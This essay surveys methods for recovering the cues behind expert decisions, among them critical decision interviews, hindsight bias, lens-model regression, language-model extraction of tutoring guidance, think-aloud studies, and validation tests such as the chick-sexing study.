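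Eye-tracking is limited in a different way, because people can look at something without using it. One leader said he often looked at the monitor while thinking about something else. He could also have learned the patient's blood pressure without looking at the monitor, if a nurse had read it out. Gaze data are therefore better for ruling out a visual cue than for showing that a leader used it. If a leader never looked towards an injury before giving an order, he probably did not rely on seeing it.

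For *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues filmed one coronary bypass and cut the recording into 14 clips, one for each stage of the operation. They showed the clips to three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, they asked where the expert has to make decisions, which communications are critical, what can go wrong, and how to prevent or solve such problems. In 16 hours of interviews, they identified 137 "cognitive processes": 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. All nine experts mentioned the decision about when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine.

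The questions were about what normally happens at each stage, so the answers describe usual practice rather than particular decisions in the operation on film. Dias and colleagues also kept every answer, however few people gave it, and counted a safety checklist twice because it came up both as a communication and as a strategy. The total of 137 is therefore not a count of recovered cues. Their list could help a developer work out which decisions a system needs to handle. For some decisions it also gives the factors experts say they consider, but the previous studies give reason to doubt this kind of self-report.

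Instrument logs don't record what an operator was thinking, but they can show that a cue the operator reported was absent. The radar recording from HMS Gloucester, for example, showed that the reported acceleration was not there. Because a log records only what an instrument registered, an investigator still has to find out whether the operator's display showed it and whether the operator had any reason to look.

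### When the outcome is already known

People who reconstruct a decision usually know how it turned out. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect of this knowledge, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read no ending, and four others each read a different ending that he presented as true. People who read that the British had won gave that outcome a probability of about 57 percent, compared with about 34 percent among people who read no ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still gave it too high a probability.

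Fischhoff also asked people how relevant each fact in the account was, and found that their answers depended on which ending they had read. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to recover cues, because the task is to decide which facts were relevant. If Riley's contact had turned out to be an A-6, the investigators would have had the same first blip, far out to sea, and might well have said that it misled him.

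Accident investigators constantly face this problem, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker wrote *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* partly to help them avoid it. He starts by assuming that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they could see, what they knew and what they were trying to do. For an air accident, the investigator uses the voice and flight data recorders to match what the crew said and did with what the aircraft was doing at each moment. They then divide the sequence into episodes and work out what the crew could observe in each one, what their goals were and where their attention was likely to be.

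Dekker distinguishes between data that were available and data that the crew could have observed. An instrument may have displayed the right number while the crew were busy with something else and had no reason to check it. He also warns against grouping warning signs from different parts of the record. Three odd readings look alarming in one paragraph of an accident report, but the crew saw them twenty minutes apart, among hundreds of normal ones.

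An investigator can apply the same discipline to expert interviews by stopping the recording just before the decision and asking other experts what they see and what they would do. These experts won't know the outcome, so it can't influence which cues they mention. It also helps to include incidents that looked similar but ended differently, because otherwise the experts may guess that everything they are shown is an emergency. The person who made the original decision already knows the outcome, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking them to ignore it will not be enough.

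### Would another interviewer find the same cues?

One way to assess an interview method is to interview the same person twice. Klein and MacGregor say that experts seemed to remember critical incidents quite well even after a year or more, partly because they had thought about them and discussed them. But repeating a story also makes it more fixed, so an expert could give nearly the same wrong account in both interviews. Experts were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the written reports, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that the reports were accurate.

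Another way is to have two people analyse the same interview separately. They could easily disagree. Klein and MacGregor define a decision point as a moment when someone could have chosen a different course of action, including one that might have occurred only to a less experienced person. The number of decision points therefore depends partly on how many alternatives the analyst can think of, and Klein and MacGregor call this stage "largely inferential". Analysts could also classify the same decision differently. In the tanker fire, for example, when the sewer exploded, the chief kept his goals for the tanker and handed the new problem to someone else. One analyst might reasonably call this a shift and another an elaboration.

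Neither hospital study reports a figure for agreement between independent analysts. In the trauma study, a doctoral student carried out the thematic analysis and the research team discussed the results. The last three of the ten resuscitations produced no new themes, which White and colleagues took as a sign that they had enough data. But those cases involved the same group of four doctors and the same research team, and the interviewer had trained under all four, so a different team might have found other themes. In the cardiac study, one physician reviewed all the recordings and drew up the list.

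Klein and MacGregor note that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another for professional reasons, so comparing experts with each other is informative only if they answer separately. Even then, they may agree because they had the same teachers. Comparing experts with less experienced people partly avoids this problem. *Utility of Event-Based Knowledge Elicitation* reports that answers differed by level of experience, and treats this as some evidence that the approach is valid. The difference does suggest that the questions capture something people learn on the job, though this could be vocabulary as well as cues.

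Reconstructing decisions this way takes a lot of time. The fire interviews took about two hours each, and the analysts then had to transcribe them, rebuild the narrative, check it against the tapes and code every decision. The cardiac interviews averaged an hour and three-quarters. The trauma debriefings took less than eight hours of the doctors' time in total, but the researchers needed 15 months to record ten cases. At two hours per incident, interviews about a thousand incidents would take about a year of one expert's full-time work, not counting transcription and analysis. A developer can therefore use such interviews to find candidate cues, but they take too long to be a practical way to label a large training set.

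Good interviewers are scarce too. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, asks whether people can learn this work without a long apprenticeship. In 1998, Militello and Robert Hutton published a simplified set of methods for practitioners with no background in cognitive psychology, and people have since adapted it for many fields. Hoffman's "recent case walkthrough" shortens the critical decision interview to a narrative, a timeline, a round of corrections and a set of follow-up questions, but he intends it mainly for learning about a field and building rapport. *Utility of Event-Based Knowledge Elicitation* describes a technique that takes significant effort to set up but may make the analysis much simpler, because the researchers can work out in advance what answers to expect. They may then overlook a cue they did not expect.

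### Language models as interviewers

Language models could reduce these costs, because they can interview many people at once. In a field experiment in recruitment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews brought out more information relevant to hiring than the human interviews and led to 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more people were still in the job after 30 days.

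This is strong evidence that a model can conduct a structured interview well, but in a critical decision interview, the interviewer also has to notice that a cue the expert mentions came too late to matter, or think of an alternative the expert never considered. A model's wide knowledge could help, but it could also lead the model to suggest the textbook cue, which a cooperative expert might then accept.

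Interviewing more people doesn't make their self-reports more accurate. Anthropic used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work, and published the results in December 2025. About 65 percent said AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35 percent said it did the tasks for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude had found a nearly even split. The two samples were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the professionals misdescribed their own use, but it is a good reason to collect records of what people did as well as what they say.

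Models may be more immediately useful for coding transcripts. A developer can cut a transcript off before the outcome and have a model list the cues. The developer can then give the model the same transcript with each of two different endings, as Fischhoff did with his readers, and see whether the list changes. A human analyst can do this only once per incident, because they can't forget the first ending. The test will not work on well-known incidents that the model may recognise from its training data. A model that gives the same list every time may also be repeating the same mistake, so human analysts who have seen neither the model's list nor the outcome would still need to code a sample of the transcripts.

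## Can the cues be inferred from behaviour alone?

An investigator who doesn't trust experts' explanations can study their decisions instead. A single decision reveals very little, because almost anything in the situation could have prompted it, but a hundred decisions about different cases reveal much more. If a doctor's estimate of risk goes up whenever a patient is breathing faster and everything else is the same, the doctor is probably reacting to breathing rate, whatever they say in an interview.

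Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, means fitting a statistical model to many of a judge's judgments to infer the weight the judge gives each cue. Suppose the doctor reads 100 patients' charts and rates each patient's risk of getting worse from 0 to 100. The analyst lists the cues on the charts, such as breathing rate, heart rate, temperature and age, and runs a linear regression to find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues closest to the doctor's ratings. If the weight on breathing rate is 2, each extra breath per minute adds about two points to the rating when the other cues stay the same.

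The doctor doesn't have to explain anything, but the analyst has to decide which cues to list. Klein's team eventually proposed that Riley was alarmed by how far from the coast the contact first appeared. An analyst who had recorded only the speed, size and heading of every contact Riley saw could not have explained his alarm, because that distance would not have been on the list.

Another problem is that cues are often correlated. If heart rate and breathing rate rise and fall together in nearly every patient, a doctor who relies on one will give almost the same ratings as a doctor who relies on the other, and a regression can't show which one the doctor uses. An analyst can avoid this by inventing charts on which the two vary independently, but a doctor may not judge an odd, invented patient in the usual way. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reviewed five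 decades of this research and found that 62 percent of the laboratory tasks, but none of the field tasks, used uncorrelated cues. They also note that people may use one cue in one case and a related cue in the next, which a single set of weights can't represent.

### The lens model equation

The weights describe the doctor's judgment but don't show whether it is any good. To find that out, the analyst runs a second regression on the same cues, this time to predict what happened to the patients. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens, with the outcome on one side and the judgment on the other. In the 1960s, psychologists worked out an equation that relates the two regressions to the expert's accuracy:

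accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation:

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the listed cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
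- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if the doctor tends to give a higher rating than their own weights imply to patients who then do worse than the cues predicted.

The equation has two terms because regression splits each judgment and each outcome into a prediction from the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The judgments can therefore correlate with the outcomes only through the two predictions (the first term) or the two remainders (the second). The other factors are the standard deviations of these parts when judgments and outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1: Rs and Re for the predictions, and √(1−Rs²) and √(1−Re²) for the remainders.

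Suppose Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and G is 0.95. The first term is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.53. The two square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, so the second term is about 0.43 times C. If C is 0.3, the doctor's accuracy is about 0.66.

A regression that imitates the doctor is more accurate than the doctor. It applies the doctor's weights the same way every time, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy is G × Re, or 0.76. The doctor weights the cues almost perfectly on average but gives a cue too much weight one day and too little the next. The regression keeps the average weights and removes the inconsistency. Judgment researchers call this method bootstrapping, a word that means something else in statistics.

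If C is 0.6, the doctor's accuracy is about 0.79, and the doctor is more accurate than the imitation. With these numbers, the two are equally accurate when C is about 0.53.

A positive C means that the doctor knows something valid that the regression leaves out, so C is the most interesting term for anyone looking for tacit knowledge. The doctor could be using a cue that nobody listed, such as the colour of the patient's skin, or a combination that a simple weighted sum can't represent, such as a low temperature that is worrying only when the heart is racing. C doesn't identify what is missing, but the analyst can look for it in the cases where the doctor was right and the doctor's judgment differed most from the regression's prediction.

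Researchers usually call Rs "consistency", which is slightly misleading. A doctor who reacts to skin colour in exactly the same way every time will have a lower Rs if the regression leaves skin colour out. Showing the doctor some charts twice helps to distinguish inconsistency from a missing cue. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If the inconsistency is random, a perfect model of such a professional would correlate with their judgments at about 0.88, the square root of 0.78. A regression that reaches only 0.7 is missing something systematic. That may be a bias rather than knowledge, and only C shows whether it makes the judgments more accurate.

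### Do the models beat the experts?

On average, models of judges are more accurate than the judges themselves, but by much less for experts than for novices. In the 2007 version of Karelaia and Hogarth's review, which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments, the judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and the models' averaged 0.64. The models did especially well when the researchers gave the judges the cues, when the judges had little experience, and when they had no chance to learn the task. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

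C averaged only 0.05 overall, but it was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find the cues for themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). We would expect this if experts notice things that researchers fail to list. But Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many laboratory papers that did not report it, so part of the difference may come from that assumption.

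Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which the judges got feedback or could learn as they went along, reasoning that professionals often get little feedback at work. In the remaining 31 studies, with 49 tasks, the judges' accuracy averaged 0.39, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The models' advantage over the judges was 0.07 before correction and 0.23 after it. The larger figure seems too high, because it compares the models' corrected accuracy (0.62) with the judges' uncorrected accuracy. Correcting both leaves an advantage of 0.17. Kaufmann and colleagues also left C out of the analysis because it is usually small, which is reasonable for students but unfortunate for experts.

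A follow-up, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found that the model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks. The average advantage was again 0.07, but it was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, and the confidence interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) includes zero. A tie would still be useful to a developer, because the model would be as accurate as the expert and have weights that anybody can read.

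The results behind these averages differ enormously between tasks. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperatures reached 0.96. In another study in both reviews, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how long the patients lived was almost exactly zero, and models of the pathologists predicted survival no better. Judgment analysis can recover how somebody weighs the evidence whether or not they weigh it well, so a developer needs outcome data to check the weights before copying them.

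### Stated weights and fitted weights

Fitted weights can also be used to check what experts say about their own judgment. The analyst asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compares the points with the regression weights. Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest that the two will match best where there is a well-known rule about what should count, as there was for the job applicant's intelligence. Experts may also list more cues than they use. Karelaia and Hogarth mention several studies in which experts relied on surprisingly little information.

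An expert's stated weights can differ from the fitted ones even when the expert's account is accurate, because the fitted weights are uncertain when cues are correlated. A different sample of patients could shift much of the weight from heart rate to breathing rate. A fairer comparison uses both sets of weights to predict the doctor's ratings of new patients. If the stated weights predict almost as well as the fitted ones, the doctor's account is good enough for practical purposes. The analyst can also test a colleague's stated weights the same way, which is a numerical version of Nisbett and Wilson's stockbroker test.

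Experts may not gain much from seeing their own fitted weights. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, people learned most when researchers told them how the cues were related to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that information about people's own weights improved their judgments.

### Guidance extracted from tutors' replies

Regression needs numerical cues, but much expert behaviour is recorded as text. A language model can read the text and describe in words what the experts seem to be doing. (Other traces of judgment can also be used, such as how often nurses add to a patient's record or which of two answers a reviewer prefers.) Researchers have directly compared the language-model approach with interviews in one field, tutoring children in mathematics.

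In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) began by working with four experienced mathematics teachers to find out how they respond when a child makes a mistake. Two of the teachers rewrote novice tutors' replies to be more useful and caring, and met weekly with a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. These discussions led to a framework with three steps, each with a menu of options. The tutor first infers the type of error (for instance, the child guessed, misread the question or was careless), then chooses a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and finally identifies the intention behind it, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the child. The other two teachers tried the framework and could use it easily.

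The researchers then built a dataset of 700 real conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, in which teachers recorded their choices at each step and wrote their own replies. Human raters gave the teachers' replies an average score of 1.02. The language model GPT-4 scored 0.51 without the framework and 0.83 with the teachers' choices for each conversation. It scored only 0.26 with randomly picked choices, so the choices have to fit the case. But GPT-4 did just as well (0.84) when it made its own choices from the menus. The framework evidently helped the model, but the teachers' judgment about each child added nothing measurable. The results also don't show that the teachers normally think in these three steps. They could apply the framework to new conversations, but people can apply many schemes that they don't otherwise use.

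Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used the same dataset to see whether a language model could do better than the interviews. They gave GPT-4o, by now an old OpenAI model, 320 conversations. Each had a novice's reply and a teacher's reply to the same mistake. They asked it to extract the teachers' thinking as a series of decisions. One result was a list of eight steps:

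1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, and guidance based on the conversations but required to have three steps, like the teachers' framework.

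In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score of a teacher's reply to the same mistake.

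| Guidance | Study 1: gain over GPT-4o with no guidance | Study 2: how far novices scored below teachers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps required | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Guidance from conversations with no step limit performed best in both studies. It beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when it steered the model and by 0.517 points when novices read it, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who read it scored about the same as the teachers, but the confidence interval (−0.78 to 0.61) is too wide to show that they were equally good.

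### What the extracted guidance adds

Most of the gain was in tone. When novices read the extracted guidance instead of the interview framework, the gap in caring shrank by 0.818 points, but usefulness did not differ significantly. When the guidance steered the model, caring rose by 0.448, sounding human by 0.119, and usefulness by 0.170, though the usefulness gain was not quite significant (p = 0.063). In the guidance's eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort and ends with encouragement. About 60 percent of the replies from novices who had read the steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview framework, "Encourage the student" is one of many options.

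This makes the paper's title hard to accept. The interview framework was partly a tool for labelling teachers' decisions, and nobody had asked the teachers to write a page of advice for a beginner. The three-step version of GPT-4o's guidance drew on the same 320 conversations but had no separate step about caring. Novices who read it did no better than those who read the interview framework. So much of the apparent advantage of behaviour over testimony may come from the format of the guidance and whether it states plainly that tutors should be kind. A fairer comparison would have the teachers read the eight steps and write their own version at the same length.

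Cho and colleagues also tried tutoring tips from two university websites that apply to any subject. Overall, these steered GPT-4o about as well as the extracted guidance did. The extracted guidance scored higher than the two sets of tips on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but one set scored higher on caring. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations, the extracted guidance also beat both sets of tips overall. The extracted guidance therefore contains something about teaching mathematics that general advice lacks, but the interview framework may contain about as much.

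A language model, GPT-4o, did most of the scoring, so the scores could also reflect its preferences. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Forty replies spread over all the conditions are also too few to confirm a difference of a quarter of a point between two kinds of guidance. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave similar results when it rescored the replies, and so did Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they carried out the whole first study. But the guidance extracted by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, worked worse than the interview framework.

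In the first study, replies written with the extracted guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the teachers' own. This could be bootstrapping again, with the model doing better because it applies the teachers' habits more consistently than they do. Its scores did vary less between conversations. But the researchers had also changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving away the answer, and the teachers didn't know this when they wrote their replies.

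Cho and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned how the teachers make decisions rather than their style, because guidance from only one to three conversations was less effective and less stable than guidance from many. But more examples would also help with learning a style. A better test would be whether the guidance helps predict what a teacher will do in a new conversation, but the researchers scored the quality of the replies, not how closely they matched the teacher's. "Acknowledge the student's effort" describes something the teachers visibly did, but it doesn't explain which features of a child's answer led a teacher to draw a picture rather than ask a question. Under the interview framework, the tutor is at least meant to choose a strategy based on the type of error. Neither study measured whether any child learned more.

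### Adding what people say back in

A more general limitation of behaviour is that quite different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether people's spoken thoughts help narrow the possibilities. In their data, 72 people thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that might explain the choices, and kept trying to improve on the best one so far. In one condition it was given only the choices, and in the other it was also given transcripts of what the person had said.

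On average, the programs predicted choices outside the prompt better when the language model had seen the transcripts, and the fit improved for about 60 percent of people. For 69 percent of people, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best program without them. Some programs work out a value for each gamble and compare the two values directly, others first combine the possible gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble, and others follow if-then rules.

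That second figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because language models don't write the same program every time, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches using only the choices would have ended in different families. The search also used the choices outside the prompt to pick the best program, so those choices were not a completely fresh test. The improvement in fit is better evidence, since both conditions had the same advantage. It suggests that the transcripts contained information about how people chose, at least for gambles, where every cue is printed on the screen.

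Researchers used to avoid think-aloud data because analysing it took so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a map of the calculations the player had tried, in order. Two of the researchers needed over eight hours on average to map 50 attempts by hand. At that rate, the 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. The model mapped them in under two hours for $74. Its maps agreed with the researchers' maps somewhat less than the researchers' maps agreed with each other.

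These maps contain information that the answers alone don't. People tried addition about as often as multiplication, but when they set an intermediate goal, they usually aimed for two numbers that multiply to 24, and much less often for two that add up to it. A player who ran out of time would look the same in the results whether they had been working towards 3 × 8 or trying sums at random.

The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts because the player had said nothing relevant. Players who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem than players who worked silently. They solved 49 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the silent players, but that difference could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably slowed people down without changing how they worked.

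Players of the Game of 24 spent about two minutes on each problem, so they had plenty of thinking to report. An expert who decides in half a second has no time to think aloud, but even a guess afterwards about what the decision was based on can suggest a cue for an analyst to add to a regression. The analyst can then test whether the cue improves predictions of judgments that were not used to fit the regression.

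## How can one tell whether a recovered cue is the real one?

A cue that helps predict an expert's judgments may not be the one the expert uses. Investigators can check in four ways, from weakest to strongest: ask the expert whether the cue sounds right, use it to predict the expert's judgments of new cases, teach it to novices and see whether the novices make the same mistakes as the expert, or alter the cue and see whether the expert's judgment changes. This ranking applies only to whether the expert uses the cue, not to whether the cue gives the right answer.

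### Four tests

An expert's agreement with a proposed cue, or rejection of it, is weak evidence. People agree too easily, as the choice blindness experiment showed, and Riley may have done so with the clutter explanation, which is still untested. People can also reject an accurate description of what they do. Most of the ball catchers would have denied that their gaze kept rising until the catch. Experts are more useful for catching factual mistakes, such as by pointing out that the ward was too dark for anyone to see the colour of a patient's skin.

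Predicting new judgments is a better test, but when the expert is nearly always right, any accurate cue will pass it. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes professionals who sort newly hatched chicks by sex at a glance. When they disagree about a chick, they cut it open and look at its sex organs. Those organs would match a good sexer's verdicts about 99 percent of the time, even though the sexer couldn't see them when judging. The expert's mistakes are therefore the most informative cases, because a cue can't match a mistaken verdict just by being accurate. Prediction also can't separate closely correlated cues.

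One test is to teach the cue to novices and compare their mistakes with the experts'. If the novices only become more accurate, the cue is valid, but the experts may be using a different one. If the novices also begin to fail on the same cases as the experts, both groups are probably responding to much the same thing. The investigator needs to compare them with novices who have not learned the cue, because everybody tends to fail on some cases, such as a blurred picture. Even a close match shows only that the cue is enough to reproduce the experts' judgments, which the experts may reach in another way.

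The only direct test of whether a judgment depends on a cue is to change the cue and keep everything else the same. This is hard to do in a photograph, and the altered image may seem odd to an expert. An expert who has two good cues may also give the same answer when one is removed, so it is worth adding the cue to cases that lack it as well as removing it from cases that have it.

### Sexing day-old chicks

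Egg producers have no use for male chicks, but obvious differences between the sexes, such as the rooster's comb, appear only about a month after hatching. Professional sexers can tell males from females within hours. They open the chick's vent and look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98 percent of the time.

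Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published set of 18 pictures, nine of male chicks and nine of females, without seeing how the sexes differed. Then he and Shiffrar found Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They interviewed him while he sexed several hundred more, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw for themselves that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that the difference was a reliable sign.

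They then tested the cue by teaching it. Students and staff at one university judged the 18 pictures, spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, and judged the pictures again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. At another university, 16 people took the test twice without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 percent.

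The researchers also calculated how often each group judged each of the 18 pictures correctly, and correlated the groups' scores. The correlation between novices and professionals was 0.21 before the instruction and 0.82 afterwards, so the novices now tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals. The novices' new scores correlated less strongly (0.63) with their own scores from a minute earlier than with the professionals' scores.

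When the researchers split the five professionals at random into two groups, the groups correlated at only 0.57. The novices could do better than this because they were compared with the average of all the professionals, which is steadier than an average of two or three. By the usual correction for this, even a perfect model of the professionals would reach only about 0.85, so the novices' 0.82 after the instruction is close to the maximum. With only 18 pictures, however, the novices' correlations are imprecise, with conventional 95 percent intervals of about −0.28 to 0.62 before the instruction and 0.57 to 0.93 after it.

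The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test. This may be why the novices beat the professionals. The match in errors is better evidence, because the researchers had fitted the rule to the chicks' sex, not to the professionals' mistakes. But the sheet also told readers where to look and mentioned that the male's bead is usually larger, so it isn't clear how much of the match is due to the shape.

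One picture was an accidental alteration test. The camera angle had made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male, as one would expect if they rely on the bead's shape. But this is only one picture, and Carlson had described this type as difficult. A proper test would edit the outline of the bead in many pictures and change nothing else.

### What the one-minute lesson leaves out

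The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate unusual types. The most common types make up about 64 percent of males and 57 percent of females, but only four of the 18 pictures show them. The professionals never got these four wrong. If the types were weighted by how often they occur, the professionals would have scored 84 percent and the instructed novices 90 percent.

That is still well below what professionals achieve at work. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rest of the gap comes from using pictures, since a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure and watch how the bead changes shape. They tested no one on live birds, so they could not tell whether professionals use this movement as a further cue. In a test on live birds, the novices would also have had to learn to handle the chicks.

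The difference between 90 and 99 percent accuracy matters in this job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. The sexers said they took about two and a half months to reach 95 percent accuracy but two to six years to reach their best, and several said they had spent the extra time learning all the types. One had counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers learn to recognise rare types individually when the shape of the bead is unclear. If so, the recovered cue explains how sexers classify most chicks but little of what they learn after the first few months.

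Chicken sexers often say they just see that a chick is male, and one told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) argues more generally that judgments like this feel like a response to the whole but rest on separate cues that the expert can't identify by introspection. His main evidence comes from reading. Most people feel that they recognise words at a glance, but when experimenters asked whether a word was a flower and then showed "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

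Horsey also tells of some bird-watchers who saw a distant wader whose overall look, or "jizz", none of them recognised. When the bird came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Horsey tells this as a cautionary tale, but it also works as a cue-removal test, because losing one part changed the bird's overall look.

On Horsey's account, people pick up such cues unconsciously, but only if they attend to the right place, and training works by directing their attention there. This would explain why farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex chicks, and why a minute's instruction helped so much. It also suggests that teaching tests can mislead. If an instruction mainly tells people where to look, they may learn to use a different cue in that place, and their improvement will seem to confirm the cue they were taught, even if neither they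 nor the experts use it.

### Why successes alone are misleading

About half of all chicks are male, so anyone studying chick sexers sees plenty of both sexes. In contrast, investigators studying expert alarms mainly hear about the cases in which the expert was right, even though most radar contacts are not missiles and most patients on a ward are not about to collapse.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases are real alarms and the other 980 are quiet. An investigator interviews experts about the 20 alarms and finds that one cue was present in 18. The cue helps tell alarms from quiet cases only if it appears less often in the quiet ones, which nobody has asked about.

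| | Common in quiet cases | Rare in quiet cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms with the cue | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Quiet cases with the cue | 588 of 980 (60%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 |
| All cases with the cue | 606 | 67 |
| Share of these that are real | 3% | 27% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the cue is in real alarms than in quiet cases. Multiplying the starting odds of a real alarm by this ratio gives the odds once the cue is found. Here the starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 49, a probability of 3 percent, which is barely above the 2 percent base rate. A ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 49, or 27 percent. Interviews about the 20 real alarms would sound the same with either ratio.

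Even the good cue is wrong nearly three times out of four. That error rate may be acceptable if the cue only prompts someone to take a second look, but not if it prompts them to fire a missile.

The investigator can fix this by examining a random sample of the 980 quiet cases. In a sample of 50, the cue would turn up about 30 times in the first situation and two or three times in the second. It is harder to get experts to talk about quiet cases, since there is no story to tell, but this check only requires a record of whether the cue was present.

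A different comparison tests whether the expert used the cue. It compares the cases that alarmed the expert with those that did not, whatever their outcome. False alarms therefore count among the cases that alarmed the expert, and missed emergencies among those that did not. If the cue is equally common in both groups, the expert was probably not relying on it alone, however well it fits the stories.

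### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. This skill is real, but its basis is still uncertain after years of research. Earlier work found that radiologists, but not untrained people, could tell normal from abnormal mammograms above chance after a quarter of a second. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) followed this up in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. In four experiments, 49 breast radiologists saw images for half a second each and rated them from 0 to 100. The abnormal images contained subtle lesions.

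Radiologists who glanced at whole, unaltered images achieved a d′ of slightly over 1. d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer, and guessing gives 0. With a d′ of 1 and no bias, a radiologist would flag about 69 percent of abnormal images and 31 percent of normal ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Only about 0.3 percent of women who attend screening have breast cancer, so fewer than 1 percent of those flagged this way would have it. With unlimited time, radiologists reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3. A developer might still want to add whatever radiologists detect at a glance to a screening system.

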